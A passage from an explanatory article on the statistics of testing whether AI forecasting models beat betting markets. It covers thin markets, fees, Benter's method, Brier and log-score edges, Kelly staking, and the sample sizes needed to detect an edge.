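In thin markets, those with few traders, a single bet can move the price a long way, and an old price may stay in place because nobody has traded. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared an ordinary exchange with a market in which a program always offers to trade, in an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The market with the program was more accurate, particularly on questions with few traders. But heavy trading doesn't remove every error. Bürgi and colleagues found that favourite–longshot bias was strongest in the fifth of Kalshi contracts with the least trading, but differed little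 among the other four fifths.

An exchange's total trading volume is a poor guide to how busy a particular market is. Half of the contracts in the Kalshi data attracted less than about $9,000 in total. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) estimates that roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume is sports betting, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. A question about a new law or a scientific result may have a much less reliable price than a major football match on the same exchange.

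Some markets also react slowly to news. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that a small market on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power responded to news about Iraq slightly later than the large financial markets. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared nine betting platforms during the 2024 US presidential election and found that Polymarket and the betting exchange Betfair together accounted for nearly 85% of the new information entering prices, while traditional bookmakers contributed little. A model that reads the latest news could beat a slow bookmaker's price even if its judgement is no better than the bettors'.

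In long-running markets, the price also reflects the interest traders give up by tying up their money. Suppose a contract has a 95% chance of paying $1 in a year, and a trader could earn 4% interest elsewhere. The contract is worth only about 91 cents to that trader today. A trader betting against the event would pay at most 4.8 cents for a No contract, which corresponds to a Yes price of 95.2 cents. At Yes prices between about 91 and 95 cents, neither side has a reason to trade, unless the exchange pays interest on the money it holds. Page and Clemen, cited by Bürgi and colleagues, used this effect to explain why the prices of distant events were too low for favourites and too high for longshots. Le likewise found that prices were too close to 50% when the outcome was more than a month away.

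### Closing odds and inside information

A bookmaker's opening odds are a first estimate. Over the following days, players get injured, coaches announce line-ups and bettors take any odds that look too generous. The bookmaker changes the odds in response. The closing odds include much of this information, which makes them harder to beat than the opening odds.

Suppose a bookmaker opens at 2.10 on the home side and closes at 1.90, as in the first section's table. With the margin removed proportionally, the closing odds imply a 50.1% chance of a home win. If that probability is correct, a bet at the opening odds has an expected profit of 5.2%, because 0.501 × 2.10 = 1.052. The same bet at the closing odds has an expected loss of 4.8%.

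A model can therefore make an imaginary profit if researchers let it use recent news but settle its bets at old odds. This is a concern with the World Cup test by Ding and colleagues, which used opening odds for knockout matches. KellyBench, by Grady and colleagues, used odds from near kickoff, which are harder to beat.

Prediction market prices also become more accurate as a market nears its close. Bürgi and colleagues found that on Kalshi the average gap between price and outcome shrank each day over the last ten days, and shrank most on the final day. Some of that final improvement may come from markets that stay open during the event. A price from the last minute of a match is very accurate, but it would be unfair to judge a forecast made before kickoff against it.

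Some traders know things that are not public. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investigation by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, which looked for suspicious accounts with bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35% or less. It found 152 such accounts that had bet on military events, with an average win rate of 97.2% and total winnings of $8 million. The win rate alone does not prove that these traders had secret information, because a search for lucrative long-shot bets will turn up winners. But the authorities have made arrests in some cases of suspected insider trading.

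Traders can spread inside information into the market price by copying insiders' bets. Hours before the US began bombing Iran, a suspicious account bet on military action, and two other traders copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. After trades like these, a model that reads only public news may be less accurate than the market price, however well it reasons.

Insiders can also make a market worse by scaring other people away, since few people want to bet against someone who may already know the answer. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that Tradesports contracts on the next Supreme Court retirement and the future of the papacy attracted very little trade, although many people were interested in both subjects.

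### How large a disagreement has to be

A bet is profitable on average only if the price is wrong by more than the cost of betting. At odds of 1.90, a bet breaks even if the event happens 52.6% of the time. If researchers remove a 5% margin proportionally, the implied probability is 50.1%, so the true probability must be at least 2.5 percentage points higher to cover the margin. With this method, the break-even probability is always 1.05 times the implied probability, so the gap in percentage points is wider for favourites. An event with an implied probability of 80% must have a true probability of 84% for the bet to break even, compared with 10.5% for an event with an implied probability of 10%.

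If the model's forecast of 55% is right, the expected profit at odds of 1.90 is 4.5% of the stake. But if the true probability is halfway between the model's estimate and the market's, at about 52.5%, the bet has a small expected loss. A model can be right about the direction of the market's error and still lose money by overestimating the size of that error.

Prediction markets have costs too. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer 0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) dollars per contract, where *P* is the price in dollars, and rounded the total up to the next cent. Before rounding, the fee was 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract and 0.63 cents on a 10-cent or 90-cent contract. Kalshi has since started charging people who post offers as well. In Polymarket data up to March 2026, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found some markets with fees and some without. Studies therefore need to use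 the fee that applied to each market at the time of the trade.

The gap between buying and selling prices, called the spread, is often a bigger cost. In the inflation market, a Yes contract cost 32 cents and a No contract 72 cents, so the midpoint for Yes was 30%. The table adds Kalshi's earlier fee to these prices and compares them with the football odds.

| Bet | Implied probability | Probability needed to break even | Gap in percentage points |
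|---|---|---|---|
| Home win at odds of 1.90 | 50.1% | 52.6% | 2.5 |
| Away win at odds of 4.20 | 22.7% | 23.8% | 1.1 |
| Inflation above 0.3%, Yes at 32 cents | 30.0% | 33.5% | 3.5 |
| Inflation above 0.3%, No at 72 cents | 70.0% | 73.4% | 3.4 |

A model that put the chance of high inflation between 26.6% and 33.5% would have had no profitable bet at the prices on offer. It could have posted an offer to buy at 29 cents, but perhaps nobody would have accepted. Traders are also most likely to accept an offer when news has just made it a bad one for the person who posted it. Even so, Bürgi and colleagues found that people who posted offers did better than people who accepted them. Counting every contract equally, those who posted offers lost 9.6% on average, while those who accepted them lost 31.5% after fees. These averages are so poor because they give cheap longshots as much weight as expensive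 favourites. Before fees, traders as a group break even, because one side's loss is the other side's profit.

Fees can also affect how closely a price matches the true probability. In Whelan's model in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, the two are equal when there are no fees. They remain equal when both sides pay the same trading fee, but generally not when there is a fee on winnings.

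### Benter's test for new information

*Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (Benter, 2008) describes a computer system that William Benter developed for betting on horse races in Hong Kong. He first used a model to estimate each horse's chance of winning from information such as its past performances, then combined these estimates with the probabilities implied by the public's bets.

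For each horse, let *f* be the model's probability and *m* the public's. The combined probability is proportional to *f*ᵃ × *m*ᵇ, rescaled so that the probabilities in each race add up to 100%. The logarithm of this product is *a* log *f* + *b* log *m*, so *a* and *b* are the weights on the two log probabilities. A computer finds the weights that give the actual winners of a large set of past races the highest probabilities overall, which is the same as minimising log loss.

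The model adds nothing to the price if the best value of *a* is zero, but a value clearly above zero means the model contains information that the price lacks. The weight *b* can correct a simple bias in the price. When *a* is zero and *b* is above 1, for example, the formula raises the estimated chances of favourites and lowers those of longshots. A model is therefore less likely to get a positive *a* merely by correcting this favourite–longshot bias.

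Comparing two accuracy scores can't separate these cases. A model that copies the market price and adds a random error of about one percentage point would have an average Brier score only 0.0001 worse than the market's, so in almost any test it would seem to match the market. But its forecasts would contain no information that the price lacks, and with enough data Benter's method would give them a weight close to zero. The risk is greatest when researchers show a model the price, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-5.

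The opposite mistake is to dismiss a useful model because its score is worse than the market's. Suppose the market's probabilities are typically wrong by 5 percentage points and the model's by 10, and the errors are independent. A simple average with 80% of the weight on the market and 20% on the model is better than either:

| Forecast | Typical error | Amount added to the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
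| Market | 5.0 points | 0.0025 |
| Model | 10.0 points | 0.0100 |
| 80% market, 20% model | 4.5 points | 0.0020 |

The average is better because the model's and the market's errors partly cancel out. The model's forecast might reflect something about a horse's training that the public has ignored, but leave out several things the public knows. In this example, the model should get some weight as long as the correlation between its errors and the market's is below 0.5. It should get no weight if it makes the same mistakes as the market plus some of its own.

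Researchers should choose the weights for combining the market price with the model's forecast on one set of events and test the combined forecast on another, because weights can fit chance patterns in a particular sample. The price and the model's forecast should also date from the same moment, so that the model doesn't get more weight just because it had access to later news.

A model may improve a forecast when combined with the market price and still not make money. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for the model and 0.7 for the market, and a bookmaker offers 1.90 on each side of a yes-or-no event. The market's implied probability is 50%, and a bet needs a 52.6% chance of winning to break even. If the model's forecast is 60%, the combined forecast is 53.0%, and the expected profit is only 0.8% of the stake. If the model's forecast is 58%, the combined forecast is 52.4%, which is too low to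 justify a bet even though the model and the market differ by eight points.

Grady and colleagues explain that Benter staked only a fraction of the amount given by the Kelly formula, in case the combined forecast was wrong. He also limited his bets because they changed the odds. In a betting pool, the winners share the money, so each extra dollar on a horse reduces the payout on every dollar already bet on it.

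## Scoring an edge in probability and in money

Benter's method tests whether a model's forecasts contain information that the price lacks. Most studies report something simpler, either how far the model's score beat the market's or how much money its bets would have made. A model can beat the market on one of these measures and lose on the other, and a little algebra shows why.

### The Brier edge over the market

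Let *b* be the market's implied probability, *p* the model's forecast and *x* the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The Brier edge on one question is the market's squared error minus the model's:

(*b* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)²

A positive edge means the model did better than the market. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calls the edge the Alpha Score. The benchmark takes questions from Polymarket and uses the midpoint of the buying and selling prices at the forecasting deadline as *b*. If the midpoint is 0.60, the model's forecast is 0.80 and the event happens, the edge is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

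One outcome is mostly luck, so the expected edge matters more. Suppose the event's true chance is *q*. The model's squared error is (1 − *p*)² with chance *q* and *p*² with chance 1 − *q*, which gives an average of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term comes from the event's own uncertainty, and even a forecaster who knew the true chance could not avoid it. The market's expected error contains the same term, so it cancels:

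expected Brier edge = (*b* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)²

The expected edge is positive only if the model's forecast is closer than the market price to the event's true probability. Nobody can observe that probability for a single event, so researchers average the edge over many questions (the next section covers how many they need).

A model that copies the price has *p* = *b*, so the two squared errors are identical and the edge is zero on every question. Copying on most questions also dilutes a real edge. If a model has an expected edge of 0.02 on the tenth of questions where it disagrees with the price, and copies the price on the rest, its average edge is 0.002. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only the questions where the forecast differs meaningfully from the price, although researchers would have to set the threshold beforehand.

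Subtracting the market's score also adjusts for how hard the questions are. Yang and colleagues treat the market's score as a rough measure of how predictable an event was at the time of the forecast.

### Where an edge comes from

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. The forecasts first go into bands of similar probability, and then

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − sorting power

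Uncertainty is *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of questions that end in "Yes". Calibration error is the average squared gap between a band's forecasts and the share of its events that happened. Sorting power, which meteorologists call resolution, is the average squared gap between that share and *r*. It is high when a forecaster separates the events that will happen from those that won't.

The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. It is 0.25 if half the events happen and 0.09 if a tenth do. A Brier score of 0.12 is good when half the events happen, but when a tenth do, it is worse than forecasting 10% every time. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* uses a separate base rate for each group of questions.

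The model and the market face the same questions, so the uncertainty term is the same for both and cancels out of the Brier edge. A model can then beat the market only by sorting events better or by being better calibrated. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. The market gives 50 events a 60% chance and the other 50 a 40% chance, and the events in each group happen at exactly those rates. The model divides the events into two different groups of 50. It gives one group an 80% chance, but 70% of those events happen, and it gives the other a 20% chance, but 30% happen.

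| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Sorting power | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market (60% and 40%) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Model (80% and 20%) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Model, corrected to 70% and 30% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The model gains 0.03 from better sorting and loses 0.01 through overconfidence, which leaves an edge of 0.02. Correcting the overconfidence would raise the edge to 0.03.

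Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that prices in busy markets are already close to calibrated, so a lasting edge has to come mainly from sorting, which requires information the market hasn't priced in. This is less true where prices have a known bias, as in political markets. In Yang and colleagues' data, GPT-5's expected calibration error was 0.042 and the market's was 0.069, so GPT-5's tiny lead on the Brier score may have come partly from calibration.

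The split is only a rough guide to very small edges, because it ignores differences between forecasts in the same band. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov illustrate it with simulated forecasters, each making about 350 forecasts. For one of these, the edge over the market calculated from the parts is 0.001, while the actual edge was 0.004. Chance also distorts the parts. With 350 forecasts in ten bands, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show a calibration error of about 0.006.

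### Profit depends on being on the right side

A Yes contract bought at price *b* has an expected profit of *q* − *b* before costs, where *q* is the true probability. The model recommends Yes whenever its forecast is above the price, and the bet is profitable on average if *q* is above the price by any amount. But a positive Brier edge requires *q* to be above the midpoint between the price and the forecast.

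Yang and colleagues give an example with a price of 0.50 and a true chance of 0.60. One forecaster says 0.45 and another says 0.90. The first is closer to the true chance and has the better expected Brier score, 0.26 against 0.33. But the first buys No and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while the second buys Yes and gains 10 cents.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out how the score and the profit are related. Suppose a bettor buys 2(*p* − *b*) Yes contracts, or the same number of No contracts if the forecast is below the price. Bigger disagreements then get bigger bets, and before costs

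expected profit = 2(*p* − *b*)(*q* − *b*) = expected Brier edge + (*p* − *b*)²

The last term is the squared difference between the forecast and the price, which is never negative. A forecaster with a positive Brier edge therefore expects a profit under this rule, as long as the bets don't push the price up too much. A forecaster with no edge, or a slightly negative one, can expect a profit too.

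Gu and colleagues applied the rule to 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, assuming that the bets would not move prices. With one of its prompts, GPT-5.5 had a worse Brier score than the market but still made a profit of 16.8% of the money staked (with an uncertainty range from 2% to 33%). The worse score cost it 15.4%, and the disagreement term added 32.2%. But less accurate forecasters do not generally make money. The researchers also built artificial forecasters that scored clearly worse than the market, and all of them lost money.

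In *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, Hubáček and Šír (2020) argue that bettors have an advantage because a bookmaker has to price both sides, while a bettor can take only the side that looks too cheap. Hubáček and Šír prove that a model less accurate than the market can still make systematic profits if its errors differ enough from the market's, and they train models to make different errors.

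Such profits can be small. In the previous section's example, the market was typically wrong by 5 percentage points and the model by 10, with independent errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model picks the right side about 65% of the time and gains about 1.8 cents per contract before costs. On average, only a fifth of any disagreement between the model and the price comes from an error in the price. So to cover costs of 3.5 points, as in the inflation market, the model would have to bet only when it disagreed with the price by more than 17.5 points.

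Conversely, a model can have a positive average edge and still lose money. Suppose a model correctly forecasts 70% for a contract priced at 50 cents, and forecasts 6% for each of ten contracts priced at 5 cents whose true chance is 3%. Its average Brier edge is about +0.003. But betting a dollar on each contract loses 33% of the stake on average, because the good bet earns 40 cents and each of the ten bad ones loses 40 cents. Under the rule of Gu and colleagues, nearly all the money would go on the good bet, and the expected profit would be 36% of the amount staked.

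Equal stakes may help explain GPT-5's 6% loss in the test by Yang and colleagues. The prices on offer probably also contributed. By the same measure, a forecaster who adopted the market's probabilities got back 90 cents per dollar.

### The Kelly stake and the growth of a bankroll

Kelly staking maximises the expected logarithm of the bankroll, because gains and losses compound. A bettor who gains 50% and then loses 50% has 75% of the original money, although the average of the two returns is zero.

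Suppose a bettor stakes a share *f* of the bankroll on Yes contracts at price *b*. Each dollar buys 1/*b* contracts. For every dollar in the bankroll beforehand, the bettor has 1 − *f* + *f*/*b* dollars if the event happens and 1 − *f* if it does not. A bettor who believes the forecast *p* chooses *f* to maximise

*p* ln(1 − *f* + *f*/*b*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the Kelly fraction:

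*f* = (*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

At a price of 0.60, a forecast of 0.70 calls for a stake of 0.10 / 0.40, or a quarter of the bankroll.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show what happens to the money of someone who bets this way. Each dollar becomes *p*/*b* dollars if the event happens and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*) if it does not. The expected log growth is therefore

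*q* ln(*p*/*b*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*))

If there are no costs, the growth rate of a bankroll under full Kelly staking equals the model's average lead over the market on the log score, which is the market's expected log loss minus the model's.

Grady and colleagues write the same quantity as a difference between two distances from the truth:

expected log growth = *D*(*q*, *b*) − *D*(*q*, *p*)

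Here *D*(*q*, *b*) = *q* ln(*q*/*b*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *b*)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the price equals the true chance and rises as they move apart. The bankroll grows on average only if the model's estimate is closer than the market price to the true chance by this measure.

With three or more outcomes, as in football, the Brier score and Kelly staking can give sharply different results. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the market gives three outcomes chances of 80%, 10% and 10%, a forecaster gives them 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster has the better expected Brier score, yet Kelly staking on the forecaster's probabilities loses 28% of the bankroll on average. The forecaster's expected log score is worse than the market's because the forecaster gives the most likely outcome only a 4% chance.

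### One disagreement, scored three ways

Suppose the price is 0.60, the model's forecast is 0.70 and the true probability is 0.65. The price is too low, as the forecast implies, but by 0.05 rather than 0.10.

If the true chance is 65%, the model and the market are both wrong by five points, so the expected Brier edge is zero. The edge is 0.07 if the event happens and −0.13 if it does not.

A flat bet, with the same stake every time, makes money on average because the bettor pays 60 cents for a contract with an expected value of 65 cents. The expected profit is about 8% of the stake.

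Full Kelly staking puts a quarter of the bankroll on the bet. Each dollar becomes $1.17 after a win and 75 cents after a loss. The market's divergence from the truth is 0.0053 and the model's is 0.0058, so the expected log growth is about −0.0005 per bet. If the bettor makes 100 such bets and wins 65, the bankroll ends at 95% of its starting size. The average final bankroll over all possible runs is almost eight times the starting size, but a few extremely lucky runs account for most of that.

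With half the Kelly stake, the expected log growth is about +0.005 per bet, and 65 wins in 100 bets increase the bankroll by 70%. The model was right about the direction in both cases, but full Kelly staking earned nothing because the stake was too large. Someone who knew the true chance would have staked 12.5% of the bankroll, half of what the model staked at full Kelly. Staking twice the ideal amount wipes out roughly all the growth.

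The result depends on where the truth lies:

| True chance | Expected Brier edge | Expected profit on a flat bet | Log growth, full Kelly | Log growth, half Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the market is right) | −0.01 | 0% | −0.023 | −0.005 |
| 65% | 0 | 8% | −0.0005 | +0.005 |
| 70% (the model is right) | +0.01 | 17% | +0.022 | +0.016 |

Staking half the Kelly amount instead of all of it gives up about a quarter of the growth if the model is right, but avoids about three quarters of the loss if the market is right. Benter staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount for this reason, and *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) also recommends doing so.

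Beygelzimer and colleagues give a more precise reason for staking less than the full Kelly amount. Staking a fraction *k* of that amount is the same as staking all of it on a blend of the forecast *p* and the market price *b*, *kp* + (1 − *k*)*b*. Half Kelly therefore treats the forecast of 70% as 65%, the true probability in this example. A bettor who trusts the model less should use a smaller fraction.

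Full Kelly staking can fail badly with real forecasts. Comparisons published by Gu and colleagues imply that, in their simulations, it lost the whole bankroll for four of five selected models and made a profit of over 1,200% for the fifth. Gu and colleagues attribute the failures to the method's sensitivity to miscalibrated probabilities.

### The dispute over profit as a measure

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object to ranking forecasters by profit because profit depends on timing, stake size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. If two bettors both forecast 0.70 when the price is 0.60, one who cares only about expected profit stakes everything, while a Kelly bettor stakes a quarter of their money. They also point to *Prediction Arena*, where models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket, a difference so large that accuracy alone is unlikely to explain it.

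*Beyond Forecasting* supports this objection with a small, preliminary replay. The researchers kept the forecaster fixed and changed only the rules for selecting trades, sizing them and limiting risk, and the trading results changed substantially.

A profit may also come from a general bet that happened to pay off. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested AI agents that traded stocks. No run had a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market explained, and a simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent. Researchers can similarly compare betting agents with a simple rule, such as always backing the favourite.

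Grady and colleagues defend betting results as a measure because an AI agent has to turn its predictions into useful actions. A model can be more accurate than the public on average and still go bankrupt if it misjudges its advantage on some bets. KellyBench therefore scores the agent after each matchday by the change in the logarithm of its bankroll. One agent wrote a correct function for fractional Kelly staking but never used it when placing bets, a failure that a Brier score would not have revealed.

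Both arguments are sound, but they concern different abilities. To show that AI forecasts better than bettors, a study needs to find an edge in Brier or log score, because a model can profit with forecasts that are worse than the market's. Showing that an AI system can make money requires betting results at prices it could have got, with all costs included.

| Measure | Question it can settle | What it leaves open |
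|---|---|---|
| Brier edge | Are the forecasts closer to the truth than the prices? | Whether bets would cover their costs |
| Log-score edge | Would a full Kelly bettor's money grow if there were no costs? | The effect of costs and smaller stakes |
| Weight in Benter's formula | Does the model add information to the price? | Whether the model is accurate on its own |
| Return on flat bets | Do equal bets on the model's side make money? | How accurate the probabilities are |
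| Growth of the bankroll | Does the whole system, including its staking, make money? | Whether the forecasts or the stakes are responsible |

Grady and colleagues also compared their agents' log loss with the market's and found that the agents lost money mainly because their forecasts were worse. Poor staking often made the losses larger. Readers can calculate the first four measures themselves if researchers publish each forecast with the price and the outcome, but they can't recover the forecasts from a profit figure alone.

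## How many bets it takes to detect an edge

Suppose again that a model gives the home side a 55% chance of winning and the odds imply 50%. If the home side wins, the model's Brier edge over the market is 0.0475. If not, the edge is −0.0525. Even if the model is exactly right, its edge averages only 0.0025, about a twentieth of the typical swing from match to match. A test needs enough matches for these swings to cancel out.

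### The luck in a single question

As before, let *b* be the market's probability, *p* the model's forecast, *q* the true chance and *x* the outcome (1 or 0). Multiplying out the squares in the Brier edge gives

(*b* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)² = *b*² − *p*² + 2(*p* − *b*)*x*

The outcome appears only in the last term. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is *q*(1 − *q*), and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. So, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show,

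variance of the edge = 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)²

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures the typical size of the swings. When the true chance is near 50%, it is about equal to the gap between the model and the market, so a 5-point gap produces swings of about 0.05.

Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the standard deviation by √*n*, which gives the standard error. Halving the effect of luck therefore takes four times as many questions.

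### From luck to a sample size

Researchers usually say they have detected an edge if a forecaster with no edge would do that well less than 5% of the time. For this, the average has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. To clear that bar in 80% of tests, which is a statistical power of 80%, the true edge must be another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 in total. Solving for the number of questions gives

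*n* = 2.487² × 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)² / edge²

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume true chances of 50% and a constant gap of 15 percentage points between model and market. The number of questions needed to detect an edge is then 0.139 divided by the square of the edge. The table compares their figures with those for a model whose probabilities are correct.

| True Brier edge | Questions if the gap is always 15 points | Gap if the model is correct | Questions if the model is correct |
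|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 348 | 14 points | about 309 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 10 points | about 618 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 7 points | about 1,236 |

If the gap between the model's forecast and the price stays constant, halving the edge quadruples the number of questions needed, because the edge shrinks while the swings stay the same size. A model that is always 15 points from the price has an edge of only 0.005 when the true chance is about 9 points from the price, in the direction of the model's forecast. Such a model is right about the direction of the market's errors but exaggerates their size.

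If the model's probabilities are correct, its edge equals the square of the gap between its probability and the market price. A smaller edge then comes from smaller gaps, which also make the results vary less, so halving the edge only doubles the number of questions needed. Real models make errors, so they will usually need more questions than the last column shows.

The constant-gap assumption becomes implausible for large edges. The paper's table also lists an edge of 0.10, supposedly detectable with 14 questions. If the forecast is 15 points from the price, an edge that large would require the true chance to be about 41 points from the price.

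Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also suggest that bolder forecasts reduce the standard error, but under their formula bolder forecasts increase it. Boldness makes an edge easier to detect only if the forecasts are good. If they are correct, doubling the gap between forecast and market price doubles the swings in profit but quadruples the edge.

Yang and colleagues found a difference of 0.003 between GPT-5 and the market on 1,367 events. If GPT-5's probabilities were exactly right, reliably detecting an edge of that size would take about 1,500 events of similar difficulty. If its probabilities instead differed from the market's by 15 points on every event, detecting the same edge would take more than 11,000. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live test of Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster on 64 markets. The system's developers considered that too few to distinguish it from the market. A model with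 correct probabilities would have to disagree with the price by about 31 points on a typical question for 64 questions to be enough.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's paper includes a ranking of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and other models, but the scores come from a simulation that used the models' names only as placeholders. The simulation does illustrate how weak a test of about 350 questions can be. Three of the simulated forecasters based their forecasts on the true probabilities rather than on the price, yet none of their edges, which ranged from 0.003 to 0.005, was statistically significant.

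Showing that the price is wrong takes far fewer questions than showing that the model is more accurate. In the previous section's table, a 10-point disagreement has an expected edge of −0.01 if the market is right and +0.01 if the model is right. Telling these two cases apart takes about 155 questions, a quarter of the 618 needed to show that the edge is above zero.

### Betting profits

A profit on fair bets shows only that the price was wrong in the direction the model indicated. But the amount won or lost on each bet is large compared with the profit a good bettor can expect from it.

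At even odds, a $1 bet gains or loses a dollar, so the standard deviation is about $1. If the expected return on the money staked is *r*, the number of bets needed for 80% power is 2.487² × (1 − *r*²) / *r*². That is about 2,470 bets for a return of 5% and 15,500 for a return of 2%.

Detecting an edge takes more bets at longer odds, because most of the profit comes from a few large wins. At decimal odds *O*, the variance of the profit on a $1 bet is (1 + *r*)(*O* − 1 − *r*). At even odds, where *O* is 2, this is 1 − *r*², as before. The table also shows the smallest return that a test would detect 80% of the time with one bet on each of the 380 matches in a Premier League season, or on each of the 104 matches in the 2026 World Cup.

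| Decimal odds | Bets to detect a 5% return | Bets to detect a 2% return | Detectable return, 380 bets | Detectable return, 104 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 1,170 | 7,570 | 9% | 15% |
| 2.00 | 2,470 | 15,500 | 13% | 24% |
| 4.00 | 7,660 | 47,000 | 24% | 47% |
| 10.00 | 23,200 | 142,000 | 45% | 97% |

The figures for small samples at long odds are rough because the formula assumes that the average follows a bell curve. A bettor who backs 104 outsiders at odds of 10 may win only ten times, which is too few for that assumption to hold closely.

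Returns this large would be extraordinary. *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl* reports a profit of 3.4% of stakes over nearly 20,000 bets with a system Buchdahl publishes. *A view from the Pinnacle*, a blog post about football odds, notes that nearly 7,000 bets may not be enough to distinguish skill from luck when the expected return is 4.2%. For that return at odds of 3, the formula gives a similar figure of about 7,150 bets.

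Over 104 bets at even odds, the standard error of the return is about 10 percentage points. A model that gained or lost 10% during the World Cup may therefore have had a small edge or none.

### Linked questions and repeated runs

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. But an exchange may list dozens of contracts on one election, and a model that misjudges the national result will do badly on most of them. Those contracts therefore provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

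Suppose the questions come in groups of *m*, and the edges within a group have a correlation of ρ. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent questions that would give the same precision, is

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If 350 questions come in 50 groups of seven and the correlation within each group is 0.3, the effective sample size is 350 / 2.8 = 125. This calculation follows from the method that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for questions in related groups. A test that would detect an edge 80% of the time with 350 independent questions would detect it only about 44% of the time with these grouped questions.

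Miller measured the effect on ordinary tests of language models. One mathematics test has 2,500 questions, made by translating 250 problems into ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the one that treats all the questions as independent, so they gave only about as much information as 700 independent questions. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05. Standard errors that are too small seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error is 50% too small, a result that seems to be two standard errors above zero is only one above.

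Running a model many times on the same matches has the same problem. Ten runs on each of 104 matches produce 1,040 forecasts of only 104 results. If the edges of different runs on a match have a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size is 114, and more runs can't raise it above 116. Similarly, four models betting on the same World Cup provide less than four tournaments' worth of evidence.

Repeated runs are still useful because a model can give different answers to the same question, and averaging them removes some of this randomness. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in comparisons of two models, this randomness usually mattered more than the choice of questions, so averaging could greatly increase statistical power. The paper studied existing evaluations, not forecasts of future events. In forecasting, the outcome also depends partly on luck, which averaging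 a model's answers cannot reduce.

Researchers can correct for linked questions by calculating the standard error from groups of related questions, or by giving related questions less weight. Metaculus has used such weights in its tournaments for AI forecasters. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov acknowledge that they assumed independence when calculating their sample sizes, and they recommend calculating the standard error by group when several markets concern the same event.

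### Many entrants and chosen winners

On average, one in twenty forecasters with no edge will pass a test at the 5% significance level. If twenty such forecasters take the test and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. One analysis of ForecastBench included 527 entries. If none of them had an edge, about 26 would still pass by luck.

The simplest remedy for this multiple-testing problem, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With twenty entrants, each has to pass at the 0.25% level, and detecting an edge of 0.02 with a constant 15-point gap takes about 750 questions instead of 348. With 527 entrants, it takes about 1,180. Because the number of questions needed rises slowly with the number of entrants, large competitions can still produce convincing winners if they run long enough.

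*evalci* (2026) describes a software library that automates two less strict corrections. Holm's method tests the strongest result at 5% divided by the number of tests, the next at 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on until a result fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results that pass. The library applies these corrections to every pair of models (190 pairs for twenty models), including pairs the user might not have reported.

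The number of tests also includes analyses that researchers ran but didn't report. A model with no overall edge will probably seem to have one in some sport, month or price range if researchers check enough of them.

Another remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and test it on a different set. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus picked its team of top AI forecasters using only questions that its professional forecasters had not answered. It then compared the team with the professionals on 99 other questions. Any luck that helped a system make the team could not raise the team's score in that comparison.

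The professionals beat the AI team by 1.25 points, on a scale where zero means equal performance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the AI team. Metaculus warned readers not to treat this as a tie, because there was too little data to conclude that the true difference was zero. Given the width of the interval, a test like this would detect a difference of about 4.5 points 80% of the time and could easily miss a smaller one. In the comparison from the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points, far above that threshold.

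### Stopping when ahead

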